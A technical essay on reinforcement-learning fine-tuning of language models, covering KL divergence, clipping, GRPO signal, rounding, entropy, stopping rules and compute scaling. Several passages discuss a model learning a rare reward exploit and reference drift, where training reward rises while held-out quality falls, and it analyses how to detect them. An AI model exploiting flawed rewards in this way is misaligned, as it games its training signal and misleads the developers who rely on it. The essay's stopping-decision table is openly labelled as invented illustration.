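Forward KL can keep growing after the penalty's KL has levelled off. For a prompt with a starting success rate of 10%, the idealized run has a forward KL of 3.8 nats at 99% success, 5.9 at 99.9% and 8.0 at 99.99%, while the penalty's KL never exceeds 2.3. The increase comes from wrong answers becoming ever rarer. If forgetting follows forward KL, a long run could keep increasing forgetting with almost no further gain in reward. The digit experiment doesn't show whether it does, because both directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well.

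A developer can test whether sampling from the model itself limits change by training the same starting checkpoint on answers from another source, with the same optimizer settings and number of updates. If this second model moves much farther from the checkpoint, the number of updates alone did not keep the first model close to it.

### Clipping and the accumulation of small updates

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. For each token, they compute the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With a clip range of 0.2, a token in a well-scored response stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a badly scored response stops once it falls below 0.8. Trust-region methods also aim to keep each update small, but they limit its KL divergence directly.

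If every ratio stays within a fraction c of 1, the KL divergence for a token is at most about c²/2. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound proportional to c² as an implicit restraint that remains when the KL penalty is zero. With c = 0.2, the bound is 0.02 nats per token, which is loose for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response reached it, the KL divergence for the whole response could reach 20 nats in one update. Clipping also removes a token's gradient only after its ratio has left the range, so one large step can overshoot. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect.

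Clipping also uses a new reference for each batch, the policy that generated it. It therefore limits how fast the policy moves from one batch to the next but not the total change, which depends on whether the updates point in the same direction.

For a small change Δ in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues use the standard approximation

KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each parameter change affects the output probabilities. If T updates Δ₁, …, Δ_T each have a KL of ε and F stays roughly constant, the total is

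KL ≈ ½ · (ΣΔᵢ)ᵀ F (ΣΔᵢ) = Tε + Σ_{i<j} ΔᵢᵀFΔⱼ.

The last sum has T(T − 1)/2 terms, one for each pair of updates. If all updates are identical, each term equals 2ε and the total is T²ε. If the updates point in random directions, the terms average to zero and the total is about Tε. If the updates oppose each other, the total can be even smaller.

Real updates combine a shared direction with noise. If a fraction a of each update's KL comes from the shared part, the total is about ε(aT² + (1 − a)T). For ε = 10⁻⁶ nats this gives:

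| Updates | Random directions | 1% shared | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |

Even if only 1% of each update's KL is in a direction shared across updates, the shared part overtakes the noise after about 100 updates. From then on, ten times as many updates produce close to a hundred times the divergence. The KL of each update stays the same throughout, so a developer who measures only that would miss the faster growth.

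The approximation fails once the policy has moved far. In the example with two equally likely responses, a step of 0.01 in the log-odds has a KL of 0.0000125 nats. A hundred such steps in the same direction should give 0.125 nats by the T² rule, and the exact value is 0.11. A thousand should give 12.5, but the exact value is 0.69, because the probability of A has nearly reached 1. The quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw without a KL penalty suggests that the updates in their runs had a consistent direction, at least on average.

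Clipping still applies in a longer run, but it only limits how far the model moves per update. The total divergence divided by the sum of the individual updates' KLs measures how much the updates point in the same direction. This ratio is near 1 if their directions are random and near T if all T updates are identical. A developer can also check how often clipping was active. If it almost never was, clipping cannot be what kept the model close to its starting point.

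### Prompts that give no signal

In GRPO, a group of responses adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient when all of them are correct or all are wrong. For a group of 16, the chance of this is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the success rate. It is almost zero at p = 50%, 19% at 10% or 90%, 85% at 1% or 99%, and 98% at 0.1% or 99.9%.

A run can contain many updates in which only a few prompts affect the model. If a model changes little when trained on problems that it nearly always solves or nearly always fails, the reason may be a lack of signal, and the number of steps is a poor measure of how much training took place.

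Unanimous groups do not necessarily reduce the average size of the update. If a method subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, as in the version of GRPO that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the average over many groups is 15/16 of the exact gradient at any success rate. Unanimous groups contribute nothing, but mixed groups contribute enough to make up for them, so learning comes in bursts. Updates are small near success rates of 0% and 100% because the exact gradient itself is small where rewards hardly vary. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Razin and colleagues, which found that the speed of reinforcement learning depends strongly on this variation.

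Dividing by the standard deviation makes the bursts larger. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the single wrong one gets a weight of −3.87 and each correct one gets +0.26. If the model solves a prompt 99% of the time, most groups produce no signal, but an occasional group with one wrong response pushes the model strongly away from whatever error it happened to sample.

In a longer run, training on other prompts can make the model more likely to succeed on a prompt it has always failed, and the first success removes the restraint on that prompt. The restraint grows stronger on prompts the model learns to solve, so a run on a fixed set of problems can slow down by itself as more of them reach a 100% success rate. Extra steps may then change the model very little.

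Several common choices remove this slowdown. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, so every update contains prompts with a signal. Developers may also replace solved problems with harder ones. A secondary reward can have a similar effect. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, but one loses 0.1 for excessive length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that response a weight of −3.87, the same as for a wrong answer in the earlier group, and the weight would be no smaller if the deduction were 0.001. The prompt would then train the model to write shorter answers, even though it no longer provides a signal about correctness.

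When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, the reward produces no gradient for that prompt. The policy's responses to it can still change, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters. Unlike the reward or a step limit, a KL penalty still produces a gradient in this case, which pulls the responses to that prompt back toward the reference model.

### Small learning rates and rounded weights

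A small learning rate counts as part of the step limit, so a longer run offsets its effect. It becomes a separate cause of small change when it makes updates so small that they are lost to rounding in the format that stores the weights.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. After reinforcement learning, the unchanged share was almost the same with a KL penalty (69.8%) as without one (68.8%). They suggested that the main cause was training on data close to the policy's own distribution, and that most weights stay untouched throughout the run.

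Later experiments suggested that the sparsity came from rounding. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format and got the same performance with no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate instead, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Most of the weights that appeared unchanged had therefore received updates too small to register in bfloat16.

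The smallest change that bfloat16 can record depends on the size of the weight. Neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%, and a weight must move by half that gap before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, half the gap is 0.00006. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step, so the stored value changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction. For a weight of 0.0001, half the gap is only 0.00000024, and a single step can be enough.

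The effect of rounding on a longer run depends on where it happens. Many training programs, including the one that Zhu and colleagues used, keep a float32 copy of the weights for the optimizer. Small updates accumulate there and appear in the bfloat16 weights once they are large enough, so rounding only delays the change. A program that stored only bfloat16 weights would round away every update of 0.000001 to the weight of 0.02, however many steps it took. Rounding would then be a lasting but accidental restraint on larger weights, and a higher learning rate or a more precise format would remove it.

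In public models, the share of weights left unchanged falls slowly with training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that in one run it fell and then levelled off near 80%. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint. Three trained on mathematics or code had 46% to 54% of their weights unchanged, while two from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which trained for more than 3,000 steps, had 36% and 38%. The ProRL models also used more varied data, so run length may not be the only reason for the difference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, but Mukherjee and colleagues counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes in small weights.

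#### Which weights move

Zhu and colleagues found that runs from one checkpoint changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict, even with different data and algorithms. Rounding does not explain this overlap. Reinforcement learning also changed principal weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest directions, less often than chance would predict, and it changed weights close to zero more often. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions much more than reinforcement learning did, including in a comparison of two models with similar mathematics scores.

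One experiment tested whether the structure of the pretrained weights caused the pattern in where updates occurred. It rearranged two layers of a Qwen model without changing the model's outputs. After training, the overlap between the locations of its updates and those of an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The original arrangement of the weights therefore helped determine where the updates went.

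Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for directions of low curvature, where a change in weights affects the model less. Measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for long responses, so they used principal weights as a stand-in. The curvature they are describing is the pretrained model's sensitivity to a change in weights, while in the quadratic case it is the curvature of the loss that training reduces. Their interpretation therefore need not conflict with the quadratic case, in which gradient descent learns steep directions first. Adam also weakens the link between steepness and movement. For both reasons, the quadratic formulas are a poor guide to which parts of a language model a short run will change.

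This pattern seems to persist in longer runs. Between steps 240 and 1,200 of one run, more weights changed, but the changes stayed concentrated in the same rows and columns. The strongest directions also remained stable in the long ProRL run. But stable weight matrices do not guarantee stable behaviour, and the total change can still grow.

The direction of updates can also matter more than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared two methods that freeze the original weights and train small added matrices. LoRA initializes these matrices without regard to the principal directions of the original weights, while PiSSA initializes them from those directions. Both methods ran for 200 steps at the same learning rates. PiSSA often collapsed early at the higher rates, while LoRA stayed more stable, so the step limit alone did not prevent collapse.

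## Measuring the change and choosing when to stop

The same number of steps can change a model very little or a great deal, so a developer who relies on a step limit still has to measure the result. The amount of change varied widely across six runs in *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026), which trained a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times. Every update used 32 prompts with 8 responses each, but the runs differed in learning rate, starting checkpoint and training problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

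| Training problems | Learning rate | Updates | KL at the end | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ | 140 | 0.084 | +12.0 points |
| MATH | 10⁻⁵ | 140 | 0.003 | −0.5 points |
| Four other runs | 10⁻⁶ | 94 to 421 | about 0.0002 | no clear gain |

In the GSM8K run, the KL divergence averaged 0.013 over the first 20 updates and 0.084 over the last 20. The longest run at the lower learning rate had three times as many updates, but its final KL divergence from the starting model was about 400 times smaller. Its step budget was 30% of the GSM8K run's, which accounts for part of the difference. But the divergences of the GSM8K and MATH runs differ by a factor of 28 even though the two runs had the same budget.

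Marchenko and colleagues attribute this to the initial success rate, which was about 30% on GSM8K and 77% on MATH. Groups in which every response is correct give no signal. But if the model solved every MATH problem 77% of the time, only 12% of groups of 8 would be all correct, so this can't be the whole explanation unless success varied a lot between problems. The two runs also began from different checkpoints.

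The successful run improved slightly on two tests of other abilities, by 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.5 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The runs at the lower learning rate would pass any test for small drift, but the models learned almost nothing.

### What to sample and from which model

Estimating the KL used in the penalty requires responses sampled from the current policy. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

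Forward KL predicted forgetting better than reverse KL in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Estimating it requires samples from the starting checkpoint rather than from the model being trained. The starting checkpoint never changes, so one set of its responses can be used for the whole run.

Every measurement should use the same prompts. A useful set includes training prompts, new problems of the same kind, and prompts from uses the training doesn't cover, such as conversation or requests the model should refuse. The developer should look at each group separately, and at the largest values as well as the average. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.1 nats and one has 90, the average is only about 1 nat.

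At step zero the two models are identical, so the measured divergence should be zero. If it isn't, the cause is in the software. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a record of failed and repaired runs on two eight-GPU machines, reports that storing part of the sampling program's memory in 8-bit numbers produced a KL of 7.61 per response between two copies of the same policy.

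### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains how to estimate the divergence from samples. For a response y sampled from the policy π, let r = π₀(y)/π(y), where π₀ is the starting checkpoint. The three common estimators are

k1 = −ln r,

k2 = ½ (ln r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The estimate is the average over many samples. In the example with two responses, the starting checkpoint gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The table shows the estimators after a small change, which raises A's probability to 0.55, and a large one, which raises it to 0.9.

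| Policy and true KL | Estimator | Value if A | Value if B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.55, 0.0050 nats | k1 | 0.095 | −0.105 | 0.0050 | 0.0998 |
| | k2 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| | k3 | 0.0044 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |
| A at 0.9, 0.368 nats | k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| | k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| | k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

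The average of k1 is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative and much larger than the divergence itself. After the small change, a developer would need about 40,000 samples to get the standard error of k1 to a tenth of the true value, but only two samples with k3.

k3 has the same average as k1 because r averages exactly 1 under the policy, so adding r − 1 changes nothing on average. It is never negative, and for small changes the added term cancels most of the noise. k2 is also steady but slightly biased, and the bias grows with the change. After the large change it underestimates the divergence by 23%, and k3 is no longer any steadier than k1.

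k3 therefore works best token by token, where most changes are small. The sum over a response's tokens is still an unbiased estimate of the divergence for the whole response. Applied to the whole response at once, k3 fails. At a distance of 80 nats, r is practically zero for every response the developer will ever sample, and k3 is just k1 minus 1.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a further improvement to the estimate. Both models compute a probability for every possible next token, so a program can calculate the exact divergence at each position, and the only remaining randomness comes from which text is sampled.

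All of this assumes that the samples come from the policy being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation for its reinforcement-learning library, the average of k3 over tokens from any other source is still never negative, but it doesn't estimate KL in either direction. The samples no longer match the policy when a program reuses a batch after several updates, or when it samples at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens, but scores the text at the normal one. Marchenko and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9.

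An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Verma warns that many GRPO programs put k3 directly into the loss, where its gradient is not that of the intended penalty. On samples from the current policy, k3's gradient follows that of forward KL. In the example with two responses, when A has a probability of 0.9, this pulls the log-odds back with a strength of 0.40 instead of 0.20. If A's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.1, the pull is 0.09 instead of 0.22. So β in such a program doesn't mean quite what it does in the theory, and an experiment that compares a step limit with "a KL penalty" may be testing a different penalty.

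### Per token and per response

Training programs often report the average KL per token, while the theory of the penalized policy uses the KL of the whole response, which is the per-token average multiplied by the number of tokens. A KL of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 80 nats over a 1,000-token response and 800 nats over a 10,000-token response.

As a reasoning model's responses get longer, its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint can grow much larger per response while staying flat per token. In one run on a larger looped model, Marchenko and colleagues saw the average response grow from 521 tokens to 2,979 within 60 steps. At 0.08 nats per token, that growth alone would raise the divergence from 42 to 238 nats per response. A limit of 10 nats per response allows 0.01 nats per token at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000.

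A large divergence per response can be harmless. Suppose a response contains 115 places where the starting checkpoint was equally likely to use either of two phrases, and the policy now always uses the same one. These add up to about 80 nats, but a reader might notice only a more uniform style. Checking which tokens contribute most helps to distinguish changes in phrasing from changes in substance.

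Marchenko and colleagues do not state in their appendix whether the divergence of 0.084 is per token or per response, or which estimator produced it. By the formula for 0/1 rewards, raising the success rate from 35% to 47%, as the GSM8K run did, takes at least 0.03 nats per response. If 0.084 is per response, it is about three times that minimum. If it is per token and a solution has 200 tokens, the divergence is about 17 nats per response, more than 500 times the minimum. A per-token average is more likely, since that is what GRPO programs usually record. The comparison between the six runs holds only if all of them used the same unit and had responses of similar length.

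Per-token KL divergence can be averaged over all tokens at once, or within each response and then across responses, and the two results can differ. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each and another has 1,900 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Averaging over all 2,000 tokens gives 0.0145 nats, while averaging within each response first gives 0.055 nats.

### Drift on the prompts

KL on responses covers only the text the model writes. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) also measured how the probability the model assigns to the prompts changed, since a language model can score a prompt just as it scores a response. During GRPO training with a KL penalty on responses, divergence on prompts kept rising while divergence on responses stayed nearly flat.

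The penalty applied only to responses, so nothing in the objective constrained the prompt probabilities. The finding shows that the KL curve can stay flat while the model keeps changing elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about runs without a penalty, where the curve for responses may also rise.

KL divergence is defined as an average over prompts sampled from the model itself, but Zhou and colleagues computed a version of k3 on a fixed set of training prompts. Their result is therefore better read as an indicator of drift than as a KL divergence in nats.

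Prompt drift, a change in the probabilities the model assigns to prompts, does no direct harm because users supply the prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue, however, that it makes training less stable. When they replaced the penalty on responses with one on prompts, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. Their method also gave more weight to prompts that were typical under the starting checkpoint, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new penalty. Measuring prompt drift takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already computes the necessary probabilities.

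### Entropy as a second reading

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. At each position it is −Σ p ln p over all possible next tokens, and programs usually report the average over positions. It is zero if the model is always certain of the next token.

Two policies can have the same KL divergence but different entropies, so a developer who records only KL can miss a loss of variety. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the run without a penalty and the penalized optimum both had a KL of 1.86 nats, but the run's entropy was 0.75 nats and the optimum's was 0.90 nats.

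KL equals the average surprisal of the policy's text under the starting checkpoint, −ln π₀, minus the policy's entropy. At the start, the two terms are equal. Suppose both are 0.40 nats per token, and KL later reaches 0.08. If entropy has fallen to 0.32 and surprisal is still 0.40, the policy's text has become less varied but is, on average, no less likely under the starting checkpoint. If entropy is still 0.40 and surprisal has risen to 0.48, the text is as varied as before but less likely under that checkpoint. The second case deserves more attention when the reward has flaws, because text that exploits those flaws is often text the original model would rarely have written.

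Entropy can fall very quickly. When Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty to fix software bugs, entropy per token fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. A limit of 100 steps, which most developers would call short, would not have prevented this collapse.

As a starting point, Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and adds that developers should measure their own thresholds. But low entropy alone is only a reason to save a checkpoint and look more closely, since a model also becomes more certain as it learns to solve its problems. Verma's rule is to stop the run only if the rewards within each group have also stopped varying and the held-out score has stopped improving.

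### What each stopping rule needs to know

Choosing a fixed step count requires an earlier run with the same model, data, learning rate and reward. Without one, the count is a guess, as the 28-fold difference between two runs of 140 steps shows. It is still useful for limiting compute and scheduling measurements.

A held-out test needs enough questions to distinguish between checkpoints. In the GSM8K run, accuracy was 46.8% at step 100 and 47.3% at step 140, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so we can't tell which checkpoint was better. The uncertainty is much larger on small tests. Verma's search agent peaked at 66.7% on a trivia benchmark with about 36 questions, where the standard error is 8 points. The same version of the agent later scored 44.0% and 55.6% in evaluations on 500 questions. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a small test favours checkpoints that scored well by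 luck. A second test set, used only once at the end, gives a fairer estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy.

The right KL threshold depends on the reward. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at different divergences for different reward models. A developer can still work out what a given threshold implies by comparing the gain in reward with the rise in KL near it. Suppose the training reward rises from 0.60 to 0.62 while KL rises from 8 to 10 nats per response. The reward has risen by 0.01 per nat, so a KL penalty with β above 0.01 would have made the penalized objective fall over this stretch.

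In the idealized case of natural policy gradient, this slope is exactly 1/(ηT). With s = ηT, reward grows at the rate Var_s and KL at the rate s · Var_s, so the ratio of reward growth to KL growth is 1/s. The effective penalty strength can therefore be estimated from the reward and KL curves, which most training programs already record, without converting Adam's learning rate into the theory's units. In a real run, some changes to the policy don't increase reward, so the slope is only a rough guide. It also depends on the training reward, so it can't show when that reward has stopped tracking quality.

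### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point that provably avoids overoptimization in tasks with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes a policy by a list η of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, η is the list of their probabilities.

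Expected reward is then the sum of each entry in η multiplied by its reward. This makes every reward function a direction in space, and the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is the angle between their directions, after removing any part that no policy can affect. The rule assumes that the developer knows an upper bound θ on this angle. Training stops before the first update for which

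(gain in proxy reward) / (distance that η moves) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after the same removal. This is also the fastest possible gain per unit of distance. With θ = 10°, training stops when the gain falls below 17% of that maximum, and with θ = 30° when it falls below 50%.

Early in training, the policy can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it has to turn because it reaches a boundary, for instance when some probabilities hit zero. As long as its path is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it makes less than a right angle with every reward that could be the true one, so all of them rise. Beyond that angle, at least one of them falls. If the gain per unit of distance only decreases, stopping at that angle gives the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

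Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated tasks, such as moving through a grid, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. They approximated stopping a single run at different times by varying the strength of a regularizer and optimizing fully at each strength. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the correct θ, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task.

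The angle θ is very hard to know for a language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But θ weights every possible response equally, including the vast number the model almost never writes, and experts can judge only the responses they see.

In the earlier prompt, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a rare exploit 1.2. If we treat each kind as a single response and the exploit is really worth 0, the angle is 69°. A developer who has never seen the exploit would compare only the rewards of correct and wrong answers, find an angle of zero, and never stop training. A developer who knew the true angle would stop before the model had learned anything, because moving probability from the wrong answer to the correct one gains reward at 78% of the maximum rate, and the rule requires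 93%.

Karwowski and colleagues note that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If it is too large, the guarantee holds but training stops too soon. A reliable answer checker makes the angle small only if the final answer is all the developer cares about. The rule also requires knowing how far η moves, which a developer can only approximate from samples.

### A worked stopping decision

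Verma describes a failure called reference drift, in which the training reward keeps rising, KL from the reference model climbs without limit, and the held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this to a KL penalty too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. Verma describes the pattern without giving measurements, so the numbers in this table are invented to fit it, with a held-out test of 500 questions.

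| Step | Training reward | KL per token | Tokens per response | KL per response | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.010 | 800 | 8 | 46% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 0.016 | 900 | 14 | 47% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.026 | 1,000 | 26 | 45% |
| 250 | 0.67 | 0.040 | 1,200 | 48 | 42% |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.060 | 1,400 | 84 | 38% |

At step 200 the held-out score is two points below its peak. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points, so the drop could be due to chance. The developer should save the checkpoint and continue. By step 250 the gap is five points and KL has almost doubled again. Testing the checkpoints from steps 150 and 250 on 2,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. If the gap remains, the developer should stop and go back to the checkpoint from step 150.

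Two false alarms are worth ruling out before that. The held-out test Verma describes caps response length, so a model can lose points because its longer answers are cut off. In the larger looped run, where responses grew quickly, three quarters of them were hitting the length limit by step 120. The evaluation may also format its prompts differently from the training program. In that case, the score is lower from the first step, and malformed answers appear in the evaluation but not in training.

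A fixed limit of 300 steps would have kept the worst checkpoint in the table. A KL threshold of 10 nats per response would have stopped the run soon after step 100, with almost no loss in held-out score. Verma suggests a KL ceiling of about 0.5, which would never have stopped this run if applied per token but would have stopped it well before step 100 if applied per response.

For the next attempt, Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001 and prefers to keep the original reference model if it is meant to anchor the policy to the base model. A developer who replaces the reference during a run still needs the original to measure the change, because KL from a new reference restarts at zero. In this example, a β of 0.001 would have been too weak. The gain in reward per nat falls from about 0.009 between steps 100 and 150 to 0.004, 0.002 and finally 0.0008, so the penalty would have exceeded the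 gain only in the last 50 steps, after the held-out score had already dropped. A β of 0.005 would have made every stretch after step 150 a net loss, but the developer could choose that value only after seeing where the held-out score peaked.

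## Recalculating when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining

A step limit keeps a model close to its starting point only while the number of steps is small. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, which weakens the limit if the extra compute goes to more updates. Much of it goes to longer responses instead, so total compute alone doesn't show how much the limit still restrains the model.

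### The shares that developers report

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The figures below are the developers' own. Composer is a series of coding models from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours, all post-training | 0.2% |
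| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 101,000 GPU-hours, reinforcement learning only | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | All post-training | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | about 570% |

Only DeepSeek's GPU-hours, published in the cost tables of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), let outsiders recalculate reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) rounds the figure for R1-Zero to 100,000 hours and gives the share as 3.75%. GPU-hours probably overstate the share of arithmetic, because a GPU usually does fewer calculations per hour when it generates text token by token than when it processes whole documents in pretraining.

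The later figures cover more than reinforcement learning. The budget in *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes the training of its specialist models, and that training affects the final model only through the text the specialists generate for fine-tuning.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training then used more compute than pretraining had. If post-training was nearly all reinforcement learning and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, reinforcement learning before the increase used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, close to R1-Zero's share. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the later model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning, 5.7 times the remaining 15%. That 15% presumably went into the open-weight model it started from, Kimi K2.5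 by the Chinese company Moonshot. But the additional training includes more next-token prediction, so reinforcement learning's share is below 85%.

Most of the available figures for the larger laboratories are growth rates. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Even after a tenfold increase, reinforcement learning could still be a small share of training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes it as a small fraction of total training cost at the time of o1 and o3.

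It is unclear whether a developer who runs both stages should split compute equally between them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), this share first rises with the total budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest part. These results come from small networks and a simplified model, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on a model that another company had already pretrained, so it could only choose how much training to add.

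Most of these developers did not rely on a step limit alone. R1-Zero had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, although its developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a penalty, though it was weak or absent for mathematics. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes KL regularization too. Composer 2's developers chose the estimator k1 over k3 because the variance of k3 grows sharply once two distributions are far apart, which suggests they did not expect the policy to stay close to the reference model. Khatri and colleagues, however, use no KL term, and they describe this as consistent with other large-scale training reports.

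### What the extra compute buys

The compute for a reinforcement-learning run is roughly

C = T · P · G · L · c,

where T is the number of updates, P the number of prompts per update, G the number of responses per prompt, L the average response length in tokens, and c the cost per token. This cost covers generating the token, learning from it and working out the reward. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separates these three uses of compute and points out that a larger policy gets fewer updates or fewer responses from the same budget, because each token costs more.

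Of the five factors, only T enters the step budget. R1-Zero used 32 prompts per update, 16 responses per prompt and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 10,400 updates, which gives a step budget of 0.031. Suppose a developer repeats this run with 20 times the compute and the same learning rate:

| Use of the extra compute | Updates | Step budget | Effective penalty strength, relative to R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
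| More updates | 208,000 | 0.62 | 1/20 |
| Longer responses | 10,400 | 0.031 | 1 |
| Larger batches | 10,400 | 0.031 | 1 |
| Half and half (4.5 times the updates, 4.5 times the length) | 46,500 | 0.14 | 1/4.5 |

The last column assumes that effective penalty strength is one divided by the step budget. Under this rule, which real optimizers follow only loosely, a 20-fold increase in compute can leave the penalty strength unchanged or cut it to as little as a twentieth.

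#### All of it in more updates

The damage from a 20-fold cut depends on the reward. On the earlier prompt with a starting success rate of 10%, an idealized run stopped at ηT = 2.2 has a success rate of 50% and a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. With 20 times as many updates, ηT is 44, and if the answer checker is perfect, the divergence is at its limit of 2.30 nats.

The same example also has a one-in-a-million exploit that earns slightly more than a correct answer. At ηT = 2.2 its probability is about 8 in a million, too low for any developer to find it by reading samples. At ηT = 44 its probability is 6%, high enough to reveal the flaw in the reward.

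The reward curve gives little warning of this. Khatri and colleagues fit the reward R as a function of compute C with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting reward, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. They added compute by going over the same prompts more times, so more compute meant more updates. With B = 1, a run that stops at C_mid has made 50% of its possible gain, and one with 20 times the compute has made 95%. The gain in reward has not even doubled, while the effective penalty strength has fallen to a twentieth.

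#### All of it in longer responses

Longer responses can use a great deal of compute. R1-Zero's developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, so each of the last 2,200 updates could take twice as much compute as before, or even more, because attention takes more compute per token in long texts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions single attempts at a task that span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 tokens per attempt uses up a 30-fold increase in compute without adding any updates.

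The two runs that Khatri and colleagues scaled furthest show how loosely the number of steps depends on compute. A model with 8 billion parameters took 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours, or 13.5 GPU-hours per step. A mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token, took 7,100 steps in 50,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many steps with half the compute.

However, the divergence per response can grow under the same step budget, because longer responses can accumulate more divergence even when the divergence per token stays constant. A KL penalty on whole responses would increase with it, but a step limit would stay the same.

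#### Larger batches

Averaging the gradient over 20 times as many responses cuts the variance of its sampling noise by a factor of 20. Adam keeps the size of each update roughly constant, so with less noise, more of each update goes in the direction that successive updates share.

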